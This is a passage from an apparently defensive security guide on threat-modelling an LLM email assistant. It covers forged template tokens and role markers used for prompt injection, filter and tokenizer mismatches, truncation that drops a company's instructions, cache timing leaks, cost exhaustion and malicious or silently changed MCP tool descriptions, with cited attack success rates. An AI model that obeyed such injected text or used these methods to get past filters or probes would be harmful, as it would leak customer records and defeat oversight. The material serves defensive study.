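To find out how common this is, Zhan and colleagues tested the 400 most-downloaded text-generation models on Hugging Face that had a chat template and a tokenizer that loads without custom code. They encoded the text of every added token with the option on and off, then grouped models whose tokenizers behaved identically, which gave 67 configurations. In 33 of these, covering 255 of the 400 models, text inside a message could still produce at least one tool-protocol token with the option on. The number of such tokens in these 33 configurations ranged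 from 1 to 19, with a median of 4. The counts include the markers around a model's reasoning, so not every token counted marks the edge of a tool result. The Llama-3.1 and gpt-oss configurations in the audit had no tool-protocol tokens that message text could produce with the option on.

The researchers then built forged text from these tokens alone. On the four models they tested, the gap was between 9.4 and 19.9 points. This attack was weaker than a forged system message on every model, by 18 to 51 points. The option therefore blocks the stronger attack but leaves the weaker one open where the example assistant reads strangers' email.

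A careful reader could easily miss this. The documentation describes the option as "Whether or not the special tokens should be split during the tokenization process." Most people would take "special tokens" to mean any token with a structural job, but here it means tokens with a particular flag in a configuration file. Further down, Hugging Face says that setting this flag "mostly changes the normalization behavior", which sounds like tidying text, and refers the reader to a second library for details. That library's *Tokenizers documentation*, also from Hugging Face, explains an added token's text, how it matches words and how it handles surrounding spaces, but not the flag. A reply on the company's forum, *How to understand the special tokens?*, explains more, warning that the list of added tokens is not a list of all special tokens and that a token without the flag may still stay in one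 piece.

Testing can also give false reassurance. If a developer turns the option on and tries the marker that opens a message, the tokenizer splits it correctly, but the tokens without the flag stay whole and the library reports no error.

One obvious workaround is to skip the scan by directly calling the part of the tokenizer that performs the merges. This works on the markers, but it also skips other preparation, so it drops leading spaces and returns nothing for emoji. The customer's email would reach the model damaged, again without any warning.

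Zhan and colleagues recommend encoding outside text separately, using a copy of the tokenizer with only the scan removed. The encoding has to be separate because the scan finds the markers again if the application turns the result back into text and then encodes the whole prompt at once. A few models, such as Kimi-K2, keep reserved tokens in the basic vocabulary and need a stricter version of this method. The application also has to track which parts of the prompt came from outside, which is easy for a whole email but harder once the model has summarised the email in a note.

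This has little effect on normal use. It changed no tokens in 545 ordinary tool outputs from AgentDojo, and the researchers found no significant drop in the number of tasks completed.

Separate encoding doesn't stop a determined attacker, however. When the researchers searched through 115 to 133 alternative spellings of the markers for each model, the best spelling came within 1.6 to 12.2 points of the undefended attack. On three of the four models, that spelling used ordinary tokens with vectors close to those of the reserved tokens. A threat model should therefore treat separate encoding as removing the easiest attack, and still include limits on what the assistant can do after reading a stranger's email.

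### Markers that are only text

Edelman and colleagues assume that special tokens "can never appear inside message content", because the tokenizer always splits them. The vLLM check shows that this isn't true of every installation. Their research is useful when the tokenizer does split the forged markers and the model receives them only as ordinary text.

In one test, an assistant reads something with one tool and then acts with another, for example by reading an email and adding a meeting to a calendar. The injected task came from the same pool as the user's own tasks, so the model had no reason to refuse it as harmful. The attack succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time on every model tested except Gemini 3.1 Pro, where the rate was 72.5 per cent. These rates are much higher than those for the malicious office tasks in AgentDojo, presumably because the models often refuse those tasks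 even when the user asks for them.

To see what misleads the models, the researchers asked them whether a snippet came from a tool result. In one set of conversations the content was misleading, for instance a tool result containing text from a user's message. In the other set the messages held random web text, so only the imitation markers could mislead. Gemini 3.6 Flash was rarely misled by content but often by imitation markers, while GPT-5.4 was misled more often by content. A forged message with both misleading content and imitation markers gives the model two false cues.

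Training a model to resist misleading content doesn't necessarily help it resist imitation markers, or vice versa. After training to resist misleading content, Qwen3.5-27B became more accurate on a few kinds of imitation marker, reaching at most 36.2 per cent, but did not improve on Qwen's own format. Training it on imitation markers didn't help at all with misleading content.

Their defence relies on the fact that the server can always identify which text came from a tool. A linear probe, a simple classifier, reads the model's internal values at each token and predicts whether the model is treating that token as tool output. If the probe classifies part of a tool result as a user's message, the system raises an alarm. The researchers first tried asking the model who had sent each passage, but this was slow, and an attacker could bypass it by adding an instruction about how to answer.

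The probes separated clean conversations from successful forgeries almost perfectly, including the forgeries that the questioning method had missed. They also beat three other kinds of probe with false alarms capped at 1 per cent. Surprisingly, they worked best when trained on conversations made of random tokens. The method detects only forged roles, so it would miss an email that doesn't pretend to come from anyone else but asks the assistant to forward a record.

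Such a probe also needs access to the model's internal values, so only the supplier of a rented model can add one. Edelman and colleagues report that Anthropic already uses linear probes to flag injected instructions for Claude Opus 5, so it is worth checking whether a system card mentions them.

### When the filter and the model read different text

Many applications pass incoming text through a filter, often a smaller model that looks for injected instructions. The filter usually has its own tokenizer, so it may divide the same text differently from the main model. A filter that has learned to react to the token for a whole word may not recognise that word when it is split into five tokens, while the main model can still interpret it. Zhan and colleagues mention *TokenBreak*, a 2025 attack by Schulz, Yeung and Evans, which exploits this by changing how the text is divided.

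Length is another source of mismatch, because a filter may accept much less text than the model behind it. Hugging Face's library can shorten text to a maximum length by cutting either end, and a filter that does this can approve a long email without reading all of it. The library can also return the part it cut off, with some overlap, so that the filter can check the email in sections. If that takes too long, the application can refuse emails above the filter's limit.

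Unicode, the standard list of characters for the world's writing systems, includes some that are invisible on the screen. The tokeniser still encodes them, so an employee who approves an email may not see everything that the model receives. Removing them all would damage some legitimate text, because certain scripts and emoji depend on them. A safer approach is to remove all but the ones the application needs before the filter or the model reads the text, and to show the cleaned version to the person who approves it.

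Disguising a marker can also weaken it. Zhan and colleagues included invisible and look-alike characters in their search. On Llama-3.1, no variation in the marker's characters exceeded 59 per cent in preliminary tests, while the best replacement made of ordinary tokens reached 92.2 per cent on the final cases. They cite an experiment by Chang and colleagues in which look-alike letters in the template lowered attack success on Qwen3 from 54.8 to 17.5 per cent.

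Under-trained tokens, an older concern, are vocabulary entries that rarely or never appeared in the training data, so the model has learned little about them and may respond strangely. In 2024, Land and Bartolo published a way to find them automatically. For most applications they are now mainly a reliability problem, but a team that runs its own model can check for them when it examines the vocabulary.

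### Questions for the threat model

For the example company, an entry in the order that AWS suggests might read: "A stranger who can email the company, while the server encodes email with the default tokenizer settings, can make part of an email look like a new message from staff, which may lead the assistant to disclose customer records." To decide whether the entry applies, and what to do about it, the team should ask:

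- Who runs the tokenizer, and which versions of its files and of the serving software are in use?
- Which added tokens does the configuration contain, and which of them stay whole when the splitting option is on? The team can repeat the audit's comparison on its own tokenizer in a few minutes.
- Does the application encode email, tool results and stored notes separately from the template?
- Do the logs record token numbers for outside text, or only the text itself?
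- Does the filter receive the same cleaned text as the model, and all of it?
- Does the team run these checks again when it changes the model, its reasoning setting or the serving software?
- If a forged message does get through, which records could the assistant open, and to whom could it send email?

The last question matters even if all the other answers are good, since text that merely resembles a marker can still mislead the model.

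### What open models cannot show about closed services

A company that rents its model can't answer most of these questions by experiment, because it sends the supplier text and has no control over the token numbers. Some services reject text that contains a reserved marker, some may split the marker, and others could conceivably let it through. For this reason, Zhan and colleagues did not study hosted services that accept only text.

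Knowing a model's name isn't enough to predict how often an attack will succeed. On Qwen3-8B, Zhan and colleagues measured a success rate for direct harm of 84.8 per cent with forged markers and 20.4 per cent with plain words. Chang and colleagues, using a hosted service, measured 65.9 and 10.7 per cent. The service may have encoded the text differently, or something else in its setup may have caused the difference, and an outsider can't tell which.

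Chang and colleagues found that forged templates worked against closed models whose own templates they didn't know, and Edelman and colleagues had similar success with newer closed models. But a high success rate doesn't show whether a reserved token got through or ordinary text misled the model. The supplier could fix the first problem in its tokenizer settings, whereas the second may require retraining or a probe. The customer can ask the supplier how it encodes text inside tool results, and whether that handling covers the tokens of the tool protocol as well as those that mark roles.

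## Experiments on context windows

A stranger's email shares a context window with the company's own rules, however carefully the application encodes it. If the two together are too long for the window, the supplier either rejects the request or removes part of it. Anyone who can send the company a long attachment can cause this, so the threat model should record which text would be removed first.

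### What providers document about overflow

The context window usually has to hold the model's output as well as its input. OpenAI counts input, output and reasoning tokens together. Anthropic's *Context windows* describes the same arrangement for Claude. Newer Claude models have a window of one million tokens, and the others have 200,000. When input and output share a window, a long email can use up the room for the model's reply. Some models may have separate limits. In *Ultra Aggressive Truncation Behavior*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user states that GPT-5 models accept up to 272,000 tokens of input and produce up to 128,000 of output, with no overlap.

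On the Claude API, input that alone exceeds the context window produces an error. If the input fits but the reply may not, models from Claude 4.5 onwards generate text until the window is full, then return a stop reason that identifies the cause. An application that ignores the stop reason could send an incomplete reply. Anthropic says chat products such as claude.ai can drop the oldest text first, so testing a long email there doesn't show how the API will handle it.

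OpenAI's *Create a model response*, the reference for its Responses API, states that an overlong input produces an error by default. If the developer sets truncation to "auto", the API instead drops items from the beginning of the conversation until the rest fits. OpenAI's Realtime API, for live voice conversations, drops the oldest messages unless the developer disables this, according to *Class RealtimeTruncation*. A company that moved its assistant from email to the telephone without changing any settings could therefore lose messages silently where it previously got an error.

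| Setting | On by default? | Are system instructions exempt? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude API and Responses API: error | Yes | The API removes nothing |
| Responses API: automatic truncation | No | OpenAI states no exemption |
| Realtime API: automatic truncation | Yes | Probably |
| Claude API: clearing of old tool results | No | Yes |
| Claude API and Responses API: compaction | No | Yes, if the application sends them separately with each request |

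The "probably" comes from another forum thread, *What does "auto" truncation in realtime api actually do?*, where a user noticed that a related setting refers to "post-instruction" tokens and inferred that truncation keeps the instructions. The inference is reasonable, but a team should test it before basing a control on it.

An application can also lose its rules when the context window hasn't overflowed. When a developer continues a conversation by referring to the previous response, the Responses API doesn't carry over the system instructions given through its `instructions` setting. OpenAI presents this as a convenience because it makes instructions easy to swap. If a developer sends the company's rules this way with only the first request, the model won't receive them from the second turn on.

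### A long attachment, worked through

Suppose the window has room for 200,000 tokens of messages, leaving aside the tool descriptions and the reply. A member of staff asks the example assistant to deal with a complaint, and to check with her before sending anything outside the company. The assistant reads the company's guidelines from memory, followed by the customer's emails, record and attachment. The sequence now contains:

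1. the developer's rules (5,000 tokens)
2. the staff member's request (1,000)
3. the company's guidelines (4,000)
4. the customer's emails (10,000)
5. the customer's record (15,000)
6. the attachment (174,000)

The total is 209,000 tokens, which is 9,000 too many.

| Setting | What goes first | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Error | Nothing | The request fails and the complaint waits |
| Truncation from the beginning, rules not exempt | The developer's rules, then the request and the guidelines | 199,000 tokens remain, with no instructions from the company |
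| Truncation from the beginning, rules exempt | The staff member's request, then the guidelines and the emails | 194,000 tokens remain, without the order to check first |
| Truncation from the middle | The guidelines or the emails, depending on where the middle is | The rules and the request remain |
| Clearing of old tool results, default settings | The guidelines | 205,000 tokens remain, which is still too many |

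In the second row, the customer's attachment has pushed all of the company's instructions to the assistant out of the context window. An attacker can do this with a long attachment alone, though a hidden instruction in the attachment would then conflict with fewer other instructions. An error is the safest of these results because someone will notice it, and the company can then split the attachment or ask for a shorter one.

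Compaction wouldn't help with this request. AWS's *Compaction* gives a default trigger of 150,000 tokens for Claude models, and the conversation has only 35,000 before the attachment arrives. After it arrives, the input no longer fits in the context window. If the attachment were 140,000 tokens instead, the total would be 175,000, which would fit and also pass the trigger. A summary would then replace the conversation, and the instruction to check first would survive only if the summary included it.

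### A documented rule and a measured one

OpenAI's rule for automatic truncation has changed. *Documentation issues*, a forum thread from 2025, quotes the earlier version, in which the API dropped items "in the middle of the conversation". *Class Response.Truncation*, in OpenAI's Java library documentation, has the same wording. The user who started the thread complained that OpenAI didn't define the middle or specify the length at which dropping began. Someone replied with a promise to ask the engineers for more detail, but a week later the user found the page unchanged. By April 2026, users were quoting the present rule, which drops items from the beginning of the conversation.

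For the example company, this revision would move the risk from the guidelines and emails to the rules and the staff member's request, so a threat model that cites the earlier wording would lead the company to protect the wrong messages.

The present rule doesn't seem to describe everything the API does, either. In *Ultra Aggressive Truncation Behavior*, a user reported that automatic truncation cut inputs above about 75,000 tokens to around 72,000, although the model's stated limit was several times higher. Another user reproduced this on GPT-5.2 with OpenAI's token-counting endpoint. The same text counted as 136,958 tokens with truncation off and 72,002 with it on. The second user then divided a text of 700,000 characters into messages of different sizes:

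| Largest message (tokens) | Messages | Total, truncation off | Total, truncation on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 136,406 | 1 | 136,406 | 72,002 |
| 77,951 | 2 | 136,414 | 130,465 |
| 68,208 | 2 | 136,414 | 136,414 |
| 58,465 | 3 | 136,420 | 136,420 |

In the second row, the total fell by 5,949 tokens. Subtracting that from the larger message leaves 72,002, the same number as in the first row. The API therefore seems to have limited each message to about 72,000 tokens by cutting text within it instead of dropping whole items.

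This was a small user test on one model, with repetitive artificial text. It doesn't show which part of the message went missing. One participant suggested that the count might be wrong and that the model might still have received everything. The original poster saw the lower figure in the usage data for real responses, but that figure could be wrong in the same way.

Nobody in the thread identifies themselves as an OpenAI employee. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists no correction to truncation between 28 May and 5 November 2026, and the reference page still said in late November that truncation starts only when the input exceeds the window. The behaviour may have changed since then without an announcement, and newer models may not share it.

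If it applied to the example, the API would cut the attachment from 174,000 tokens to about 72,000, and the conversation would easily fit in the context window. The company's rules would remain in the context, but the assistant would answer after reading less than half of the attachment, and neither the staff member nor the customer would know. A filter that checked the full attachment would have approved a different text from the one the model read.

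A developer can also inherit automatic truncation from somebody else's code. ammario (2025), a developer of a coding tool, made the tool enable it in every request to the Responses API. Overflow then no longer caused an error, so an existing test that expected one failed, and the developers had to disable truncation for that test. Anyone who used the tool and read only OpenAI's reference would still expect an error. The company should check the requests its software actually sends.

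### Clearing old tool results

Anthropic's *Context editing* describes an optional feature that clears the oldest tool results once the prompt passes a threshold (100,000 tokens by default). The feature keeps the three most recent tool uses and replaces each cleared result with a note that something is missing. The API response includes the number of results cleared, and the application still has the full history, so an auditor can reconstruct what happened.

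Clearing old tool results can improve security, because a stranger's email eventually leaves the model's input. But the API clears the oldest results first, regardless of who wrote them. In the example, the company's guidelines were the first tool result, so the API would clear them before the customer's emails. This would happen even on a model with a million-token window, because the threshold doesn't depend on window size. Developers can exempt particular tools, and the memory tool is an obvious candidate if it supplies the company's guidelines.

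Clearing an email does not remove what the model has already written about it. When an application combines clearing with the memory tool, the API sends the model a warning to save important information before clearing starts, so the model could copy a stranger's text from a temporary tool result into persistent memory.

### Compaction and what an auditor can inspect

Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes two forms of compaction, both in beta. The application can request a summary when the developer chooses, or the API can write one when the input reaches a threshold. The first form suits a security-sensitive application better because the developer can keep recent turns word for word and avoid compacting between an approval and the action it covers.

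The model writes the summary as new text after reading the customer's email. In the version built into Anthropic's software development kits, the default prompt requires the summary to cover the task, the current state, discoveries, next steps and context to preserve. It helpfully includes the user's constraints, but it does not require the source of each statement. A request from the customer's email could therefore reappear under "next steps" as though staff had made it.

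In Anthropic's example for the kits, the summary also goes into the conversation as a message from the assistant. Anthropic has trained Claude to be sceptical of instructions in tool results, but the summary doesn't mark the stranger's words as a tool result. Developers could use a custom prompt to make the summary include the source of every request. On Amazon's service, a custom prompt replaces the entire default, so it must also include instructions to record the constraints and next steps.

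Anthropic's *Compaction* describes a block that contains a readable summary, so an auditor can compare it with the original conversation and search it for planted instructions. OpenAI's version returns an encrypted item that OpenAI describes as "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable", which the customer stores and sends back but can't read.

An auditor can therefore see only the text before compaction and the model's behaviour afterwards. If the assistant later emails a record to an outsider, the auditor can't tell from the compacted item whether compaction dropped the restriction, whether the item kept it and the model didn't follow it, or whether compaction made the stranger's request part of the task. A filter can't scan the item either, and a company that must delete a customer's details can't check whether the item contains them. Asking the model what the item contains gives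 only indirect evidence, because its answer may be incomplete.

Encryption probably makes it harder for someone with access to the stored conversation to alter the item unnoticed. But it doesn't protect against a bad instruction that was in the conversation before compaction.

The way a developer uses compaction determines which text stays readable. OpenAI's *Compact a response* specifies that the separate compaction endpoint returns all user messages followed by one compaction item. The staff member's order to check first would survive word for word, while the tool results would go into the encrypted item. The customer's email would also survive word for word if the application had pasted it into a user message. With automatic compaction, OpenAI tells developers they can drop everything before the latest compaction item to keep requests small, which could remove the readable order.

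Tools need a separate check because automatic compaction preserves those that a developer added during the conversation, whereas compaction on request doesn't. A reviewer could be wrong to assume that a new summary also resets the assistant to a smaller set of tools.

The API may also reject a compaction item that it produced. LoGic142 reported in *Compaction encrypted content too long 400 error* that the API rejected one because it was 17,599,352 characters long and the limit was 10,485,760. This is one user's report, but it is another reason to keep the original conversation. The company should store a full log before each compaction and resend its restrictions afterwards. If it needs to inspect every summary, it can write its own summariser.

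### Performance on long inputs

A model may follow instructions less reliably in a long input even if the API removes none of it. Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall fall as the number of tokens grows, which it calls "context rot", but does not say how quickly they fall.

In *NoLiMa*, published in 2025, Modarressi and colleagues hid a relevant fact in texts of different lengths and asked a question that shared few words with the fact, so the model couldn't find it by matching words. GPT-4o scored 99.3 per cent with short texts and 69.7 per cent with texts of 32,000 tokens, a quarter of its context window.

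In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025), Du, Tian and colleagues gave five models problems in mathematics, question answering and coding, and lengthened the input without changing the problems. Performance fell by 13.9 to 85 per cent, even though the models could still retrieve all the relevant information. It fell even when the padding was mostly blank space. An attacker might therefore weaken the assistant's work with a long attachment that contains nothing suspicious.

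Models also perform worse when instructions are spread over a conversation. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and colleagues gave models an instruction either all at once or in pieces over several turns. Across six kinds of task, performance was on average 39 per cent lower when the instruction came in pieces. Most of the loss disappeared when the researchers listed the same pieces in one message. This suggests restating all current restrictions together before an important action, instead of relying on the model to collect them from earlier turns.

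These experiments measured success at ordinary tasks, not obedience to security rules, and suppliers have since replaced the models.

Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* reports that context editing improved performance by 29 per cent in an internal test of search tasks, and cut token use by 84 per cent in a separate test with 100 turns. These are a vendor's results for its own product, and they show whether the agent completed its task, not whether a restriction remained in effect after context editing.

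The company can test whether the assistant still follows an instruction when its input is long or has been compacted. It could instruct the assistant never to email outside addresses, give it a task that encourages it to do so, and repeat the task with short input, with long harmless padding and after compaction. The application should block the email function and log every attempt. If attempts are more common with padding or after compaction, the company knows that the instruction isn't enough and that it has to enforce the rule in code.

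### Prompt caching as a source of leaks

AI providers that use prompt caching store the results of processing the beginning of a prompt and reuse them when another request begins the same way. The second request is then faster, and the time difference can reveal that somebody recently sent the same text.

In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025), Gu, Li and colleagues investigated whether API providers cache prompts and share the cache between customers. They timed requests whose beginning should be in a cache and requests whose beginning should not, then tested whether the two sets of times differed by more than chance. To detect sharing, they sent a prompt from one account, then a prompt with the same beginning from an account in another organisation. They found caching at eight of 17 providers. Seven of the eight, including OpenAI, shared the cache across organisations.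 After they reported this, at least five providers made changes, such as ending the sharing.

An attacker can exploit the leak only by guessing the beginning of a prompt, and learns only whether the guess was right, so a long private email is fairly safe. A standard letter with one unknown name is a better target, as is a set of company rules that the attacker has partly seen.

The current documentation covers how long caches last in more detail than who shares them. For GPT-5.6 and later models, OpenAI gives a default minimum of 30 minutes, and since October 2026 developers can choose 12 hours. Under an older setting, the default for most organisations became 24 hours in May 2026. OpenAI doesn't define the boundary between customers' caches in the entries for these settings. It describes a key for grouping similar requests as a way to reuse the cache more often, not as a barrier between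 users. The company should ask OpenAI for a written description of the boundary.

Separating caches by organisation doesn't separate the users of one application, because their requests usually all go through the company's account. If customers could write to the example assistant directly, one of them might be able to test guesses about another's prompt by timing the assistant's answers. Putting a different random value for each user at the start of the prompt would prevent cache matches between users, but it would lose most of the savings from caching. The application should also hide the usage data in each response, because it includes the number of tokens read from the cache, which would let a customer check guesses without timing anything.

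### Cost exhaustion through long inputs

An attacker may simply want to increase a company's bill. When a developer chains responses, OpenAI charges for all the earlier input again at each step. The company can therefore pay for one long email many times, because every tool call leads to another request that still contains the email.

OpenAI charged $2 per million input tokens for GPT-6.1 Sol at its release in September 2026. If the assistant makes ten requests while the 174,000-token attachment is in the conversation, the attachment alone costs 10 × 0.174 × $2 = $3.48. A thousand such emails would cost $3,480. With caching, writing the attachment to the cache once at $2.50 per million tokens and reading it nine times at $0.10 per million costs about $0.59, or $590 for a thousand emails. But dropping old messages or clearing tool results changes the beginning of the prompt, so the supplier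 has to process much of it again at the higher price.

Since July 2026 OpenAI has let organisations set a hard monthly spending limit, after which the API returns errors. This caps the loss, but an attacker who uses up the budget in the first week can leave the assistant out of service for the rest of the month. The company also needs smaller limits in its own code, on email length, emails per sender and requests per task. OpenAI's setting for the maximum number of tool calls won't limit requests per task, because it counts only calls to OpenAI's built-in tools and not to the company's own functions. The application can count an attachment's tokens before sending it to the model, and hold unusually long ones for staff to review.

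## Experiments on tool use

A forged message marker or a lost instruction is much more dangerous in an assistant with tools than in one that can only reply to the user, because software acts on the model's tool calls.

### From a description to an action

Suppose the example company wants its assistant to track parcels, and a courier offers this through an MCP server, a program that makes tools available over the protocol. The application asks the server for its list of tools. Each entry has a name, a plain-language description and a schema for the arguments the tool accepts. The application sends these entries to the model's supplier along with the staff member's request.

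The Claude API puts tool definitions in the system prompt with the company's rules, and in the template that Anthropic publishes, the definitions come first. If a courier wrote the definition of a tool the company uses, the courier has therefore written part of that prompt.

The model relies heavily on tool descriptions. Anthropic considers detailed descriptions by far the most important factor in how well tools work, and advises developers to write at least three or four sentences for each. Attackers can exploit this reliance. *MCPXKIT* (2025) tested malicious descriptions that changed how agents used other, harmless tools, and descriptions that advertised their own tool as the best choice. Both attacks succeeded more than 70 per cent of the time. Newer models may resist them better, but a description can evidently do harm even if the model never calls its tool.

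Software extracts each tool call from the model's output, and developers can have the API guarantee that the call's arguments fit the schema. This prevents malformed calls, but a call with an attacker's email address in place of a customer's would still fit the schema. According to Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, some models may also guess a value the user left out instead of asking for it.

What happens next depends on who runs the tool.

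| Arrangement | Who runs the operation | When the company's code can check the call |
|---|---|---|
| Function in the application, such as sending email | The company | Before it runs |
| MCP server contacted by the application | The courier | Before the request leaves the application |
| Supplier's own tool, such as web search | The supplier | Usually only afterwards |
| MCP server contacted by the supplier's connector | The courier, at the supplier's request | Probably only afterwards |

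In the last arrangement, Anthropic's API contacts the courier's server directly, so the developer doesn't have to write an MCP client. This saves work but removes the place where the company would have put its check.

A reviewer who saves only the first request may not see every tool description. Anthropic lets developers defer tool definitions, so that a tool's full definition enters the context only after the model searches for the tool. The company should log the definitions that the model loads during a task as well as those it receives at the start.

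The result of a tool call also reaches the model as text, and it can mislead the model without containing any instruction. In *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (2026), Claude Opus 5 adopted a false code in 14 of 24 trials when a tool result contained it, but in none of the 22 scorable trials when an earlier assistant message asserted it. The task was artificial and the numbers are small, although a second study found the same pattern. Claude's training against instructions in tool results may not help here, because a false claim isn't an instruction. An attacker whose orders the model would ignore might still use a tool result to convince it that a customer has changed address.

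### What the MCP specification requires

The current revision of the specification is dated 28 July 2026. It uses "MUST" for requirements and "SHOULD" for recommendations, which implementers can depart from for a good reason. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) contains most of the relevant rules.

| Subject | Required | Recommended | Left to implementers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | Nothing about accuracy | Nothing about accuracy | Whether to compare them with the code |
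| Annotations | Clients treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server | | Which servers to trust |
| Consent | | A person can refuse any tool call; the client asks for confirmation of sensitive operations and shows the inputs | Which operations are sensitive, and what the person sees |
| Changes to the tool list | The list does not vary by connection | The server notifies subscribed clients, if it has declared that it sends notifications | What the client does after a change |
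| Inputs and results | Servers validate inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and sanitise outputs | Clients validate results before the model receives them, and log tool use | What counts as valid or sanitised |

Annotations are optional labels that describe a tool's behaviour, such as whether it can destroy data. A post on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog describes the current rule as a compromise, in which every annotation is only a hint and each client decides how much weight to give it. An application that skips confirmation for any tool labelled harmless therefore lets the tool's author decide when staff are asked to confirm an action.

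The Model Context Protocol states as a principle that users must understand and explicitly consent to all data access and operations. Its page about tools, however, only recommends human approval and does not mandate any particular way for users to interact with tools. An application could send email without asking anyone and still comply with that page. The lack of a firm requirement matters more as tools do more. In an analysis by Stein of 177,436 published tools, cited in *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026), the share of usage going to tools that change something outside the model rose from 27 to 65 per cent between November 2024 and February 2026.

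Authorisation, which determines what a caller may do, is also optional, according to IntuitionLabs' *MCP Server Permissions Architecture* (2026). The authorisation layer is for remote servers and is based on OAuth, a standard that lets a user give one program limited access to another service without sharing a password. Servers must still have "proper access controls", but the page doesn't define "proper". *The MCP Security Implementation Playbook* notes that when a server uses the OAuth layer, each access token has had to be tied to its intended recipient since mid-2025, so that one server can't reuse it at another.

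According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the July revision removed sessions, and tool lists no longer vary from one connection to the next. This helps reviewers because a server that follows the revision can't show harmless tools on a reviewer's connection and different ones on the assistant's. The list may still depend on the caller's credentials, so the company should review the list it gets with the assistant's credentials.

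Without sessions, a server that needs to keep information between calls returns an identifier, such as a basket number, which the model passes back later. The protocol treats this identifier as ordinary text. A stranger's email could contain another customer's identifier and mislead the model into using it. The specification advises servers to check on every call that the caller has permission to use the identifier, but this doesn't help if the company uses one account for all its customers.

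The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the protocol as a whole: secure defaults depend on careful implementation, clearer specifications and better validation tools. In a threat model, it's safest to assume that each recommended control is absent until someone has seen it working in the product concerned.

### Comparing descriptions with code

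Because nothing in the protocol checks a description against the program behind it, researchers have done so themselves. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, give a definition that amounts to this:

inconsistent = (claimed functions ≠ actual functions) or (actual effects ⊄ declared effects)

In the second condition, a tool does its stated job but also does something its description leaves out, such as uploading the user's query. Shi and colleagues extracted each tool's description and code, then asked a language model to compare them. They asked it once to confirm that the two matched and once to look for a mismatch, and used a further query to settle disagreements.

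Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t believe everything you read*, had earlier compared whole servers with their accompanying documentation.

| | Li and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 10,240 servers | 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers written in Python |
| Text compared with the code | README and manifest files | Name, schema and description that the model receives |
| Does a promised but missing function count? | No | Yes |
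| Result | 1,393 servers (13.6%) with less than 80% agreement | 1,907 inconsistent tools (9.93%), spread over 775 servers (35.0%) |

The server-level rates of 13.6 and 35 per cent measure different things. Li and colleagues were looking for hidden functions and counted a server only if there was a substantial mismatch across it, while Shi and colleagues counted a server if one tool was inconsistent. Li and colleagues also ignored exaggerated claims, which made up 35.4 per cent of the inconsistencies that Shi and colleagues found. Undeclared side effects made up another 24.8 per cent.

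The figure of 9.93 per cent is probably too low. It includes 2,170 tools that had no description, and without them the rate is 11.2 per cent. The detector also misses some inconsistent tools. Shi and colleagues checked its results by hand and found 5 inconsistent tools among 200 it had passed, and 8 false alarms among 200 it had flagged. They report that it finds 97 per cent of inconsistent tools, but half the tools in their sample had been flagged, while in the full collection far more passed than were flagged. If 2.5 per cent of the 15,123 tools that passed are inconsistent, as in the sample, the detector missed about 380 and the true rate is nearer 13 per cent. This estimate is rough because it rests on five cases.

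Wrong tool descriptions can lead to errors in a threat model. According to its description, one tool required the user to approve each order on a financial exchange, but its code submitted the order directly. Another tool was described as converting PDF files locally, but it uploaded them to an outside service. An analyst who drew a data flow diagram from these descriptions would include an approval step that doesn't exist and omit a flow of private documents across a trust boundary.

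Neither audit shows how many mismatches are deliberate. Many probably come from code that changed while its description stayed the same. Popular servers have mismatches too. Among the 19 servers with at least 10,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, Li and colleagues found five with 40 to 80 per cent agreement between description and code, and none with less than 40 per cent.

The company could read the code for the courier's tool if the courier publishes it, or run the tool in a closed-off environment and record its network connections. If neither is possible, the company should give the tool as little data as it can, such as a tracking number without the customer's name.

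### Descriptions that change after approval

A careful review becomes outdated if the courier later changes the tool. The next time the application fetches the list, the new description enters the system prompt without anyone at the company approving it. The courier might make such a change by mistake, or an attacker who has taken over its server might make it on purpose. Security researchers call the deliberate version a "rug pull".

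*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) compared successive versions of the 8,900 servers in the public MCP registry that had published more than one version by August 2026. It found that 40.6 per cent had changed silently, meaning that their identifiers stayed the same while the description or destination changed. For 370 servers (4.2 per cent), the remote address moved to a different host under the same registry name. Many of these changes are surely harmless, since a better-worded description counts as a silent change and companies switch hosting providers. But the protocol doesn't alert existing users when a server moves to a different host.

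In *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, Bharti (2026) followed the whole registry for 89 days and measured a slower rate of change. Only 3.32 per cent of servers changed their description within 30 days, and 6.85 per cent within 89. These figures include the many servers that never publish a second version, and they count only changes to the description text.

Neither study had access to the most important descriptions. The registry holds a summary of up to 100 characters for each server but no tool definitions, so every tool description can change while the registry entry stays the same. The company therefore has to compare the list of tools that its application receives.

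An application can detect changes to a server's tools by storing their approved names, descriptions, schemas and annotations with a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the text. If the hash of a newly fetched list differs, the application should withhold the changed tools until someone has reviewed them. Waiting for the server's notification isn't enough, because notifications are only recommended and an attacker would have no reason to send one. Bharti recommends checking whenever a hash changes, with periodic checks of everything. Rechecking only the 5 per cent of servers with the most past changes would have caught about a fifth of the known servers whose descriptions changed later.

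A hash of the description won't reveal a change in the code on the courier's server. *ProbeID* (2026) addresses this by comparing a tool's current responses with those recorded when it was approved. After 69 days, it counted seven tools whose behaviour had drifted. It excluded three others, one of which had appeared to change only because of a change on the computer doing the measuring. A difference therefore justifies reviewing the tool again but doesn't prove an attack.

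The threat model entry might read: "If the application loads new tool descriptions without comparing them to the previous ones, someone who controls an approved tool server can instruct the assistant to include customer details in a tracking request, which discloses the records."

### How benchmarks measure injection

A tool that works correctly can still return an email containing malicious instructions. InjecAgent and AgentDojo, the two benchmarks used in the experiments on forged markers, both measure how a model responds in this situation, but they work differently.

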